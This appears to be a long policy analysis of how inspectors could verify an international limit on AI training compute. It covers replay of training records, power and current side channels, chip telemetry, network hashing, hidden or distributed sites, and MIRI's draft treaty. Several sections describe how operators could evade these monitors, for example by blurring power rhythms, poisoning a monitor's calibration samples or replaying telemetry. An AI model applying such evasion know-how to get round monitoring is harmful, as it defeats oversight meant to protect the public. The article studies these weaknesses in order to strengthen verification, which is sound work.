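*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that lets an outsider check a record of training without learning the training method. After each step, the system writes a short fingerprint of the model to a tamper-evident record, and it repeats a random selection of steps to check them. On a model with 2 billion parameters, this made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. But the working version runs checking software on the trainer's own computers and assumes that the trainer can't forge the software's behaviour. That assumption may be reasonable for a research group that wants to top a leaderboard, but it is risky when the trainer is a national intelligence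 agency.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates all of these checks as "requires R&D". More fundamentally, replay can confirm that the declared training took place but cannot rule out undeclared work. An operator might even use the same transcript to account for the chips in two different halls. Inspectors therefore need a separate measure of how much work the chips did.

### Measuring power from outside

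Inspectors could use a power meter, since every operation uses energy and the operator's software can't alter a meter on the cable. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computing a perfect meter could miss.

The difficulty is that different operations use different amounts of energy. On an A100, researchers measured from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mainly on the number format. Even within a 16-bit format, the energy ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, because multiplying zeros takes less energy than multiplying some other numbers. If an operator declares 100 of these 16-bit operations, an inspector has to allow for up to 219 picojoules. An operator who chooses inputs that use only 110 could then power about 214 hidden operations, at 0.51 picojoules each, with the remaining 109.

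The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Given both constraints, Kimpson and colleagues found that the meter could miss hidden work equal to at most 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in its declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format. This upper limit is deliberately cautious, but the researchers constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. When they gave the inspector further powers, including repeating the declared work under the same conditions, the upper limit fell to 0.059.

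If an operator could also hide 0.059 of peak compute at a site with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, it could hide up to 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 196 days. At a site with 10,000 chips, this would take more than five years. A meter combined with replay could therefore be enough for a medium-sized data centre, but the largest would need other checks as well. The measurements came from the built-in energy counters of A100 chips, so the result still needs testing with real meters and many chips at once.

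Training also gives power readings a rhythm, because thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) searched for this rhythm with a method borrowed from sonar. The method would need only two power readings a second for the whole building. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

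An operator can blur the rhythm in its power use by varying the amount of work in each cycle. The most extreme version hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings. But when the researchers combined a whole day's recordings, they caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small experiments, varying the work also meant that training needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. A 29-day run would then take 56 to 106 days on the same chips, which would give inspectors more time to notice it. All the power data were simulated, though, and other machines with a similar cycle would also set off the alarm.

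### Telling training from other work

A sensor beside each chip can give inspectors more detail than a building's meter. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, and trained a classifier to tell training, ordinary use and non-AI work apart. The classifier was right 97% of the time on models outside its training data. Training stood out mainly because the current dips briefly when the chip updates the model's weights.

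They then tried to disguise training as ordinary use. A classifier trained on examples of other disguises, but not the one being tested, still detected three of the four disguises at least 99% of the time. The fourth disguise updated only a small set of added weights and surrounded these updates with decoy work. The classifier detected it 48% to 88% of the time, and adding a rule that checked for the dip raised this to at least 98%. Disguising the training also slowed it by 28% to 69%, depending on the method and the model.

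*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested these classifiers on new recordings, and they did worse. The classifier that had learned from examples of disguises caught all three runs in which training and ordinary use shared a chip, but it also labelled every sample of prompt processing as training. The classifier that had not seen such examples mostly avoided that mistake but completely missed one of the three runs. Both studies used the same model of chip, though with different equipment settings and AI models. A classifier's accuracy in the laboratory is therefore poor evidence of how it would perform in another country's data centre.

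Kimpson instead recorded the current while the chip did only permitted work, and flagged anything that differed from those recordings. This means inspectors don't have to anticipate every way of disguising training. In his test, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, after a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. He tested only a single chip and a model of 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the largest models.

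An operator could defeat this monitor by corrupting the recordings used to set its alarm threshold. Kimpson set the threshold using 340 five-second samples of permitted work. When he added 18 samples of training, 90 seconds in total, the monitor stopped detecting the best-disguised run and gave no sign that anything was wrong. It still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it only with undisguised training would think it was working. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the operator make the recordings, and they would have to test the monitor with training that resembles permitted work. Kimpson compares this to checking warheads against a reference warhead, where the hard part is proving that the reference is genuine.

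### Chip readings and network taps

Nvidia's chips already report their own power use, temperature and activity. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used one reading a second to identify training with 98.2% accuracy on nine chip models. They tested 20 families of techniques for disguising training. Without examples of a given family, the classifier still caught at least 90% of the samples in 15 of the families, but only about 43% in the hardest one.

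These readings need no extra equipment, and they don't expose the model or the data. But software under the operator's control collects them, so a dishonest operator could replay readings recorded during other work. Rahman and Tajdari say the method works against a hardware owner only if the chips can protect the readings from tampering. The classifier also wrongly labelled about 3% of other work as training. At a site with 100,000 chips doing other work, that would mean about 3,000 false alarms each time inspectors checked them all. Inspectors could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but they would then miss more real training.

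Scher and Thiergart discuss adding a secure processor beside each chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. It would sit inside a casing that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. In 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rated such a processor as needing research.

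A simpler proposal is for inspectors to limit fast connections to groups of 128 chips and allow each group only a slow connection to everything else. A written answer of a thousand words takes up a few kilobytes, so a group could still serve customers. But to train a large model together, groups would have to exchange updates to its weights. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, one full exchange is 200 gigabytes, and a training run can need many thousands of exchanges. Inspectors would need physical access and monitoring, but not access to the operator's code. However, developers are finding ways to train with less communication, so a limit that works today might have to be tightened later.

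*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre, using a device that computes a hash of each piece of traffic. A hash is a short string calculated from data. It changes completely if anyone alters the data, and nobody can practically reconstruct the data from it. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would have to keep the original data. Inspectors could later pick hashes at random and require the operator to show, inside a closed facility, that the traffic came from declared work. Checking 3,200 hashes would give them a calculated 96% chance of finding misreporting that affects one record in a thousand.

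This device would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the site, though it would not stop the training itself. It would work only if physical surveillance ensured that no other cable or transmitter could carry data out. Cankaya and colleagues have published only a design. They expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, a small fraction of the price of the chips it would monitor.

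### Whether the reported model is the one that was trained

A developer might show inspectors a flawless training transcript for a small model while selling access to a larger one. Inspectors can detect this by comparing hashes of the models' weights. During training, the developer gives them a hash of each saved set of weights. If the final hash matches that of the model now serving customers, the two models are identical. Inspectors don't need to see the weights, but they do need proof that the second hash comes from the model in use and not from a copy kept for inspections.

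Scher and Thiergart suggest obtaining that proof from trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas inside a chip that run only approved code and produce a signed statement of what they ran. The environment could compute the hash as it loads the model, both when customers use it and when inspectors test it. Some Nvidia chips already have this feature, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that current versions are secure enough against a determined state. Alternatively, inspectors could pick some answers that customers received, have the operator feed the same questions to the declared model in a closed facility, and compare the results. This takes more work, but it tests the model that the public uses.

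The check also has to cover what happened before the transcript begins. A developer could train a model in secret, call the result its starting point and declare only the last few weeks of training. Liu and Sharma avoid this by giving the verifier the model's initial state. If the developer says it is training a model from scratch, inspectors could choose a random number and require the developer to generate the starting weights from it. If the developer started from an earlier model, it would have to provide a transcript for that model too, and the treaty would have to specify whether the compute used to train the earlier model counts towards the limit.

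A matching hash shows which model inspectors have, but not whether it is safe. Scher and Thiergart note that the science of testing models is still young, so inspectors might not be able to tell what the model can do.

### Checking a limit without learning the secrets

The weights of a leading model are worth billions of dollars, and a rival could copy them onto a few disks. Chemical inspectors can protect secrets by agreeing to leave a machine covered, but an AI developer's secrets are in the files that inspectors need to check. A confidential check could let inspectors verify those files without exposing the weights.

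1. During training, the developer stores its transcript and gives the inspectors only the hashes.
2. The inspectors then choose the stretches they want to repeat. The developer can no longer change the files without changing the hashes.
3. The developer loads the chosen files into a small computer cluster that both sides have secured. The cluster compares the files with the hashes, repeats the steps and counts the operations.
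4. The cluster reports whether the files passed and whether the run stayed under the limit, and both sides then watch it erase everything else.

Even a precise total could help a competitor estimate how efficient the developer is, so the treaty might allow the cluster to report only whether the total is under or over the limit. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a variant in which customers of a private AI company repeat blocks of the work inside trusted execution environments. Each block can run separately, so many machines can share the job.

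In principle, zero-knowledge proofs could replace the trusted cluster. Such a proof lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing the numbers in it. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second to prove each update of a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model with a trillion parameters would take about a day per update, and training involves many thousands of updates. *OVIG* also finds that such proofs require too much computation for routine training of large models.

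Until such proofs take less computing power, the two sides have to rely on equipment, and each has reason to distrust what the other supplies. If the host state built the device, it could make the device falsely report compliance. If the inspectors' side built it, the device might copy the model or sabotage the data centre. Opening the device may not reveal tampering, because a malicious change to a chip can be far too small to see. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture to be good enough against a highly capable adversary.

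One proposed design tries to avoid relying on a single processor that both sides must trust. The hashes travel to the inspectors as light in a fibre, and a piece of glass splits the beam so that the host can read everything the inspectors receive. Some fields in the host's data packets are normally random and could carry a hidden message, so the device overwrites them with random numbers that the two sides generate together and neither can choose. The host can then check that no secrets reach the inspectors, and the inspectors can check that the host isn't smuggling out results.

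A government would have another reason to refuse a device that could also switch its chips off. Baker and colleagues advise caution with tools that both verify and enforce, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, nobody has yet built a prototype that would give several parties joint control over the start of a training run. Negotiators could instead agree on devices that only observe, which a state would have less reason to fear.

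## What compute inspection cannot establish

A perfect monitor on every registered chip would show inspectors what those chips had done, but it would reveal nothing about unregistered chips or whether a permitted amount of computing had produced a dangerous model. Researchers who think states can verify an AI treaty have replies to these limits, but some replies are much stronger than others.

### Undeclared sites

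Outsiders may be unable to find small data centres. The main evidence in *How to Catch a GPU* is a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres. It found every one in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts and missed all four that drew less. Ten megawatts can power roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses any AI chip's capacity as a multiple of one Nvidia H100.

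Inspectors can identify large sites by their cooling equipment, but not small ones. Ten thousand H100s fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but removing their heat takes cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or a hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioners.

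These figures assume that nobody is hiding the site. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that outsiders cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding the larger one would be difficult. The 10-megawatt figure also rests on a single public analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better, but they don't publish their results.

Sales records give a rough upper limit on how many chips a state could hide. They link about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. A million H100s could finish a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about three days. But many of the untraced chips presumably belong to small companies with no reason to publicize them. A single site with a million H100s would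 also use about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to estimate how much compute China could hide under a future deal with the United States if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. According to figures quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, the group was 80% confident that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Its median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents. These figures are consistent only if the world has more than 100 million H100-equivalents by then, several times today's stock. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains very uncertain.

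A state could try to hide a data centre under the sea. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, found that a submarine cable could easily carry the 150 megawatts that 100,000 H100s need. The heat would probably be invisible from above except in shallow, calm water. Repairs are the main obstacle. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would stop every half hour, and many faults need someone to unplug or clean a part by hand. Satellites could also watch the shipyards that build the capsules, and observers could track the ships that lay the power cables, of which there may be only 20 to 30. Teague and colleagues think a state would more likely build underground or disguise a site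 as a factory. Repairs would be less of an obstacle in a disguised factory, because technicians could walk in.

The best reply to these problems is to track chips from the factory. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that inspectors would then need to find hidden capacity only once, when the treaty starts. A violator would have to rely on chips it had set aside beforehand, and that stock can't grow and will wear out.

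Hidden sites also need staff, who might report them. Suppose each worker independently has a one in a thousand chance of reporting the site in time. The chance that at least one does so is about 10% with 100 workers, 63% with 1,000, and over 99% with 5,000. But real workers are not independent, because a government can choose loyal ones and threaten their families. Baker and colleagues accept that whistleblower programmes depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

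Inspectors are much better placed to detect unapproved runs at declared sites than at undeclared ones. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that if inspectors worked beside a company's staff, hiding an unapproved run would be like getting a plane off a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison is fair, but inspectors at a declared site may never learn that an undeclared one exists.

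### Training spread over many sites

Developers may divide a training run between sites simply because one place may not have enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a possible run that would use 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, expects developers to build larger single sites first. Nobody could hide a dozen sites of that size, but inspectors would have to add up the computation done at all of them, perhaps in several countries.

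*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this kind of run from one in which many separate participants cooperate over the internet. Slow connections are the main difficulty in internet-based runs, because participants must exchange model updates. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion weights over home connections would take 5,000 years if everyone exchanged full updates after every step.

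Participants can avoid most of this traffic by training separately for many steps and compressing the updates they send. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used both methods to train a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. Each participant had at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained for 30 steps between exchanges and compressed its updates more than 146-fold. At the usual six operations per weight per token, the training took about 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, or roughly a two-hundredth of 10<sup>26</sup>.

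In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues described a model they had trained over the internet, calling it the largest run of its kind. The model answered 67.1% of the questions in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while Meta's 2023 Llama 2 model of similar size answered 65.6%. It did worse than Llama 2 on several other tests. So training over the internet works, but the published runs are well below any limit that would concern the leading developers.

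The gap in compute between internet runs and the largest models may narrow. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the largest models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch doubts this will happen, mainly because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. The largest active network it found would need about three and a half years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

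A government wouldn't need volunteers, because it could spread its own chips over many sites. For a government, the loss of efficiency matters more. According to Epoch, dividing a run between eight groups of chips has the same effect as cutting its compute by a factor of 1.5. It extrapolates that 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as a single site to reach the same result, though nobody has tested training across anything close to that many groups. With 100,000 H100s in total, a run that takes 29 days in one hall would take about 43 days across eight sites and 174 days across 10,000.

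A developer can split a training run across sites that are each too small for their owners to have to register. The run would still count in full against a limit on total training compute, since it takes at least as many operations as it would at one site. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, found this registration gap in its own draft treaty. The draft required owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. It also banned smaller sites from training together, but the owner of one could deny that it belonged to a network.

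MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes closing the gap by also registering clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. It estimates that this would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many sites. These estimates come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to much larger scales.

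MIRI also argues that nobody could keep tens of thousands of sites secret, because technicians would have to visit every one. This argument is convincing because, although each small site is harder to see from above, more people know about the operation. It is weaker for a few dozen medium-sized sites of the kind that worries Scher and Thiergart.

### When better methods overtake a fixed limit

A limit on training compute only indirectly limits what models can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same result with fewer operations, for example by choosing better data. Suppose a model capable of helping someone design a pathogen takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train today. After two years, an equally capable model would take about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 3²) if the requirement falls 3-fold a year, or about 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> if it falls 6-fold a year. A developer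 could then train the dangerous model well within a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and inspectors would correctly report that it had complied.

Estimates of the pace of algorithmic progress differ widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by researchers from Epoch and elsewhere, found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly 3-fold reduction each year. The 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, or about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. In December 2025, Aaron Scher of MIRI estimated a reduction of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models released from 2023 to 2025, including improvements made after the main phase of training. He called this a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes.

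The table applies these rates to a result that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today, or 289 days on 10,000 H100s.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP needed after two years | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 32 days |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 8 days |
| 16-fold | 3.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 27 hours |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 2 hours |

The last two rows are a poor guide to what would happen under a treaty, because Scher measured how fast later models caught up with earlier ones, and the later models' developers could copy published methods or train on a stronger model's answers. If a treaty held back the strongest models, followers would have less to copy. But even the first row is a problem for inspectors, because a site that would have needed most of a year, giving them plenty of time to notice it, could do the same work in a month.

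Negotiators could lower the limit every year as the compute needed for a given result falls, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller sites. If that requirement falls by a factor of three each year, a result that takes 100,000 chips 29 days today would take about 11,000 chips the same time after two years, and about 1,200 after four. After a little over two years, the site would be too small for satellites to spot reliably. *How to Catch a GPU* therefore expects the search for hidden capacity to fail before the tracking of new chips or the monitoring of known ones.

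Another option is to slow the improvement in methods by restricting research. The AI Futures Project prefers this in its plan, which lets compute grow while heavily limiting new algorithms, because ideas, unlike registered chips, can spread to a secret project. But ideas are much harder to inspect than chips, since a researcher can test some of them on a few chips and no monitor can establish that she hasn't had a new idea.

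Inspectors can verify that every state keeps a technical rule, but Baker and colleagues treat the rule's effectiveness against the danger that prompted it as a separate question. If inspectors confirm that every run stayed under 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, they have established compliance with the treaty's limit. Someone else has to decide each year whether that limit still addresses the danger.

### Reinforcement learning and everyday use

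Developers used to spend nearly all of a model's training compute on pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. They now spend a growing share on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts usually takes more chip time than adjusting the weights, and it is the same kind of computation as answering a customer's questions.

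In 2025 the company Prime Intellect trained a model called INTELLECT-2 with help from volunteers' computers, using some machines to produce attempts at problems and others to adjust the model's weights based on those attempts. According to Epoch, the machines that produced attempts used four times as much compute as those that adjusted the weights. An inspector who classified machines by their activity would have counted 80% of the compute as ordinary use. A sensor that detects training by the dip in electrical current when a chip updates the weights would find no dip on the machines producing attempts, because they make no updates. Those machines can also keep working with slightly outdated weights, so slowing the connections between groups of chips would hinder them less than it hinders pre-training.

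Training compute has also become a less reliable guide to how capable a model is. In September 2025 Epoch concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5 had likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model, because OpenAI had relied more on work after pre-training. A compute limit set between the two models' levels would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5. This is only one case, and it rests on an outside estimate because OpenAI has not published the figures. Epoch also expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6, so the link between compute and capability has weakened but hasn't disappeared.

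Developers can get better results from a finished model without more training by letting it work longer on each problem or by running many copies at once. A limit on training compute does not cover these methods. Scher and Thiergart concede that future agreements may need to focus on how states use models and on what happens after pre-training.

A treaty could count reinforcement learning towards its compute limit, including the compute used to generate the model's attempts at tasks. Inspectors would then need to know which of a data centre's outputs the developer later trained on. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that checking only total training FLOP, or the split between training and use, is unlikely to be enough. Inspectors would have to follow data from one machine to another, and might end up examining answers that customers had received.

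An article in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence and foreign policy, argues more generally that improving one part of verification can make another part worse. In its account, every extra check may expose valuable secrets, and every protection for secrets leaves doubts that opponents at home can use to demand more checks. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful that checks can be both confidential and effective.

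Negotiators could avoid the problem by capping the number of chips at each site, whatever they are used for, so that inspectors would only have to count them. But the cap would restrict a hospital's diagnostic model as much as a weapons project, and governments would find it much harder to accept.

### Copied weights

Inspectors can keep track of chips because making more requires a factory, but a trained model can be copied in minutes. A model with 100 billion weights fits on a portable drive, and a single server with eight H100s has enough memory to run it. A state that steals a finished model, or gets it from an ally, never carries out the training run that inspectors are watching for. Its records of chip use could be accurate without showing that it has the model.

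Some developers publish their models' weights. Lidin and colleagues, for example, released theirs under a licence that lets anyone use them. An inspection body cannot recall a model once people around the world have downloaded it, even if testers later find it dangerous.

For models that developers mean to keep secret, Scher and Thiergart suggest closely monitoring the data centre and using strong security to stop the weights from leaving it. Recording everything that enters and leaves the building would help. This could work for a model trained after monitoring began, but it does nothing about copies that left earlier.

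Chip inspections can still limit how widely a state uses a copied model, because serving millions of people takes far more than one server. This limit is more reassuring for dangers such as replacing a country's workforce with AI, which would take an enormous number of chips. It is less reassuring for dangers such as a small group seeking advice on making a pathogen, which might need only one server for an afternoon.

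Copying also makes a breach harder to undo. Inspectors could remove Iraq's bomb material once they found it, but if a state admits to training a forbidden model and deletes it in front of inspectors, the inspectors still can't show that no other copy exists. An inspection body therefore has a much stronger reason to stop a forbidden training run before it finishes than to punish the state afterwards.

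### Whether anyone could act in time

The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council 454 days after finding it in non-compliance. In that time, a state with 100,000 H100s could complete fifteen consecutive training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, each taking about 29 days.

This comparison understates how quickly the Board can act and how much time inspectors would have. The delay was political, since the Board could have reported Iran at once if enough members had wanted to. In 1993 it reported North Korea to the Council only 51 days after requesting a special inspection there. The comparison also leaves out the preparation for a run. A state without a large data centre must first obtain the chips, put up the building and connect the power, which takes far longer than the run and leaves traces that inspectors can look for. A nuclear programme would look equally quick if one started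 counting when the enrichment plant was finished.

But a state that already has a large declared data centre only has to switch its chips from permitted work to a forbidden run. The breakout time then depends on how many chips the treaty allows in one place. With a million H100s, it would be about three days instead of 29. The researcher Tom Davidson has criticised the AI Futures Project's plan on these grounds, calling the extra compute it allows "dry tinder" because developers could quickly redirect it if the agreement broke down. Negotiators can lengthen the breakout time by capping site size, but owners then lose much of the benefit of having the chips together.

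Continuous monitoring would mostly remove the delay in detecting hidden training, since Kimpson's monitor typically detected it within seconds. Confirming the alarm would take longer. If inspectors had to follow the timetable of a chemical weapons challenge inspection, which can take eight and a half days, a site with 100,000 chips would still have nearly three weeks of training left. A site with a million chips could finish the model before inspectors were entitled to enter.

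Detecting a violation sooner does not make a board vote sooner. To get a faster decision, the treaty would have to attach consequences that take effect unless somebody votes to stop them. The snapback of sanctions on Iran worked this way, but it took 30 days, about as long as the training run, and Russia and China then refused to recognise the result. An automatic consequence would probably have to act on the chips themselves to take effect in time. One proposal in *How to Catch a GPU* is a licence built into the chip's software, which could be made to expire unless the inspection body renewed it. If the board deadlocked, the chips would stay switched off, which would give a suspected state a reason to want a quick decision.

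The main objection to making this fully automatic is false alarms. At the rate Kimpson measured on one chip, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A workable treaty would need a second, more accurate test before an alarm had any consequences, perhaps followed by a short suspension that inspectors could lift. Each step would protect honest operators but use up some of the 29 days.

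A government would also still control the building. It could cut the cables to the monitors and, if its engineers could defeat the licences, carry on training. Other states would learn within hours that something was wrong, without waiting for a board to agree on what it meant. They could stop supplying chips or restart their own training. They would have about four weeks to decide if the site had 100,000 chips, and three days if it had a million.

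## Proposed AI inspection bodies and the consent of the United States and China

Researchers have proposed several kinds of AI inspection body, which would require very different commitments from the United States and China. The strongest would monitor almost every large group of AI chips in the world and could order a country to give up its chips. The weakest would only let the two governments check each other's largest training runs.

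### MIRI's draft treaty

The most detailed plan is MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence. The draft defines this as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning behind the treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The drafters admit that they do not know international law well and that many of their numbers are guesses.

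The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with the same three organs as the OPCW. Its executive council would have 15 seats. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always hold one each, and the assembly of all members would elect the other ten. No member would have a veto, so eight governments could vote to inspect an American data centre even if the United States objected.

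Members would have to ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The limit for post-training, the further training of an existing model, would be 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Anyone planning a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need the agency's approval, and their government would have to give the agency the training code. The agency could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. These limits are low enough that the treaty would have forbidden the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP according to Scher and colleagues.

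Within 120 days, members would also have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities, where inspectors would monitor it continuously. Smaller clusters could stay in place. Whether this exemption fits the limits on training can be checked by calculating how long it would take to reach each training threshold on chips with a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, running at 40% of that speed.

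| Threshold | What it triggers | Time on 16 chips | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Reporting and approval | 18 days | 4 minutes |
| 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Ban on post-training | 6 months | 42 minutes |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Ban on all training | 5 years | 7 hours |

The exemption fits the ban on new models fairly well, since few people would wait five years for a result, but it fits the other two thresholds badly. Every 18 days, the owner of 16 unmonitored chips could complete a run large enough to require reporting. She could exceed the post-training limit in a little over six months. The draft counts any further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training, so she could start from a strong model that developers have already published.

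The last column also shows that if a state expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 chips, it would cross the highest threshold in seven hours, probably before the council had met. Crossing it would not mean that the state had built a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training is dangerous. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would still take the state 29 days, so the low limit gives other governments a few weeks of warning that a higher one would not.

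A member that suspects a hidden site can ask for a challenge inspection. The host state would have to open the site within 24 hours, while the Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive. The draft is weaker than the convention in two ways. An inspection under the draft would need a majority vote to start, whereas one under the convention goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. The inspected state would also have to approve the individual inspectors. The agency is supposed to keep lists of people both sides accept, but a state could cause long delays by accepting hardly anyone.

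Under the draft, if the council finds a violation, it can require a state to accept more monitoring or give up its AI hardware, and it can call for sanctions. If that fails, Article XII lets any member take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. These must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and the state taking them must announce its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

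This article has a serious legal flaw. It relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether that covers an imminent attack, and a training run is much further from an attack than that. The Charter also overrides other treaties, so the members of an AI agency could not exempt one another from the Charter's ban on force. Their promise not to retaliate also could not bind countries outside the treaty, though the article allows strikes on those countries too.

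The draft has an equally serious practical flaw in that its strongest means of enforcement would work only against countries much weaker than the United States or China. Several governments could bomb a data centre in a small country, as the United States and Israel bombed Iran's enrichment plants. The council could rule against the United States or China by majority vote, but bombing a data centre in either country would risk nuclear war.

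The draft is stronger on withdrawal. A state that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice, four times as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. During that year it must remove or destroy its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment while the agency watches. North Korea kept its reactor and plutonium when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so these terms are an improvement on paper. A great power could still announce its withdrawal and keep the chips, but it would then be in open breach instead of exercising a right.

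In Scher and colleagues' version, the United States and China would be the only initial members of the executive council. They argue that this reflects who holds power over AI and that a small council can change the rules quickly. Such a council would also remove much of the draft's equality. A majority of two requires both votes, so each country could block a finding against itself.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government is ready to accept their treaty. They also list its drawbacks: the United States would give up its lead, verification might leak secrets, industry would lose money, and some of the controls could serve an authoritarian government. They argue that a race to superintelligence is worse. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch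 up in perhaps a couple of years. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the restrictions later.

### An agency on the IAEA pattern

In 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most advanced AI projects. Such an agency could inspect and set standards without halting progress. States would declare their chips and their largest training runs, inspectors would check the declarations, and a board of governments would judge the results.

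Many of the IAEA's tools, including its accounts of nuclear material, its cameras and the Additional Protocol, have an obvious counterpart for AI chips. But chip inspectors would have no fixed quantity to look for, because nobody can say how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb hardly changes.

The IAEA also gained its powers slowly. It opened in 1957 but had no broad right to look for undeclared sites until the Additional Protocol of 1997. An AI agency that opened in 2027 and developed at the same pace would not gain a similar right to look for hidden data centres until 2067.

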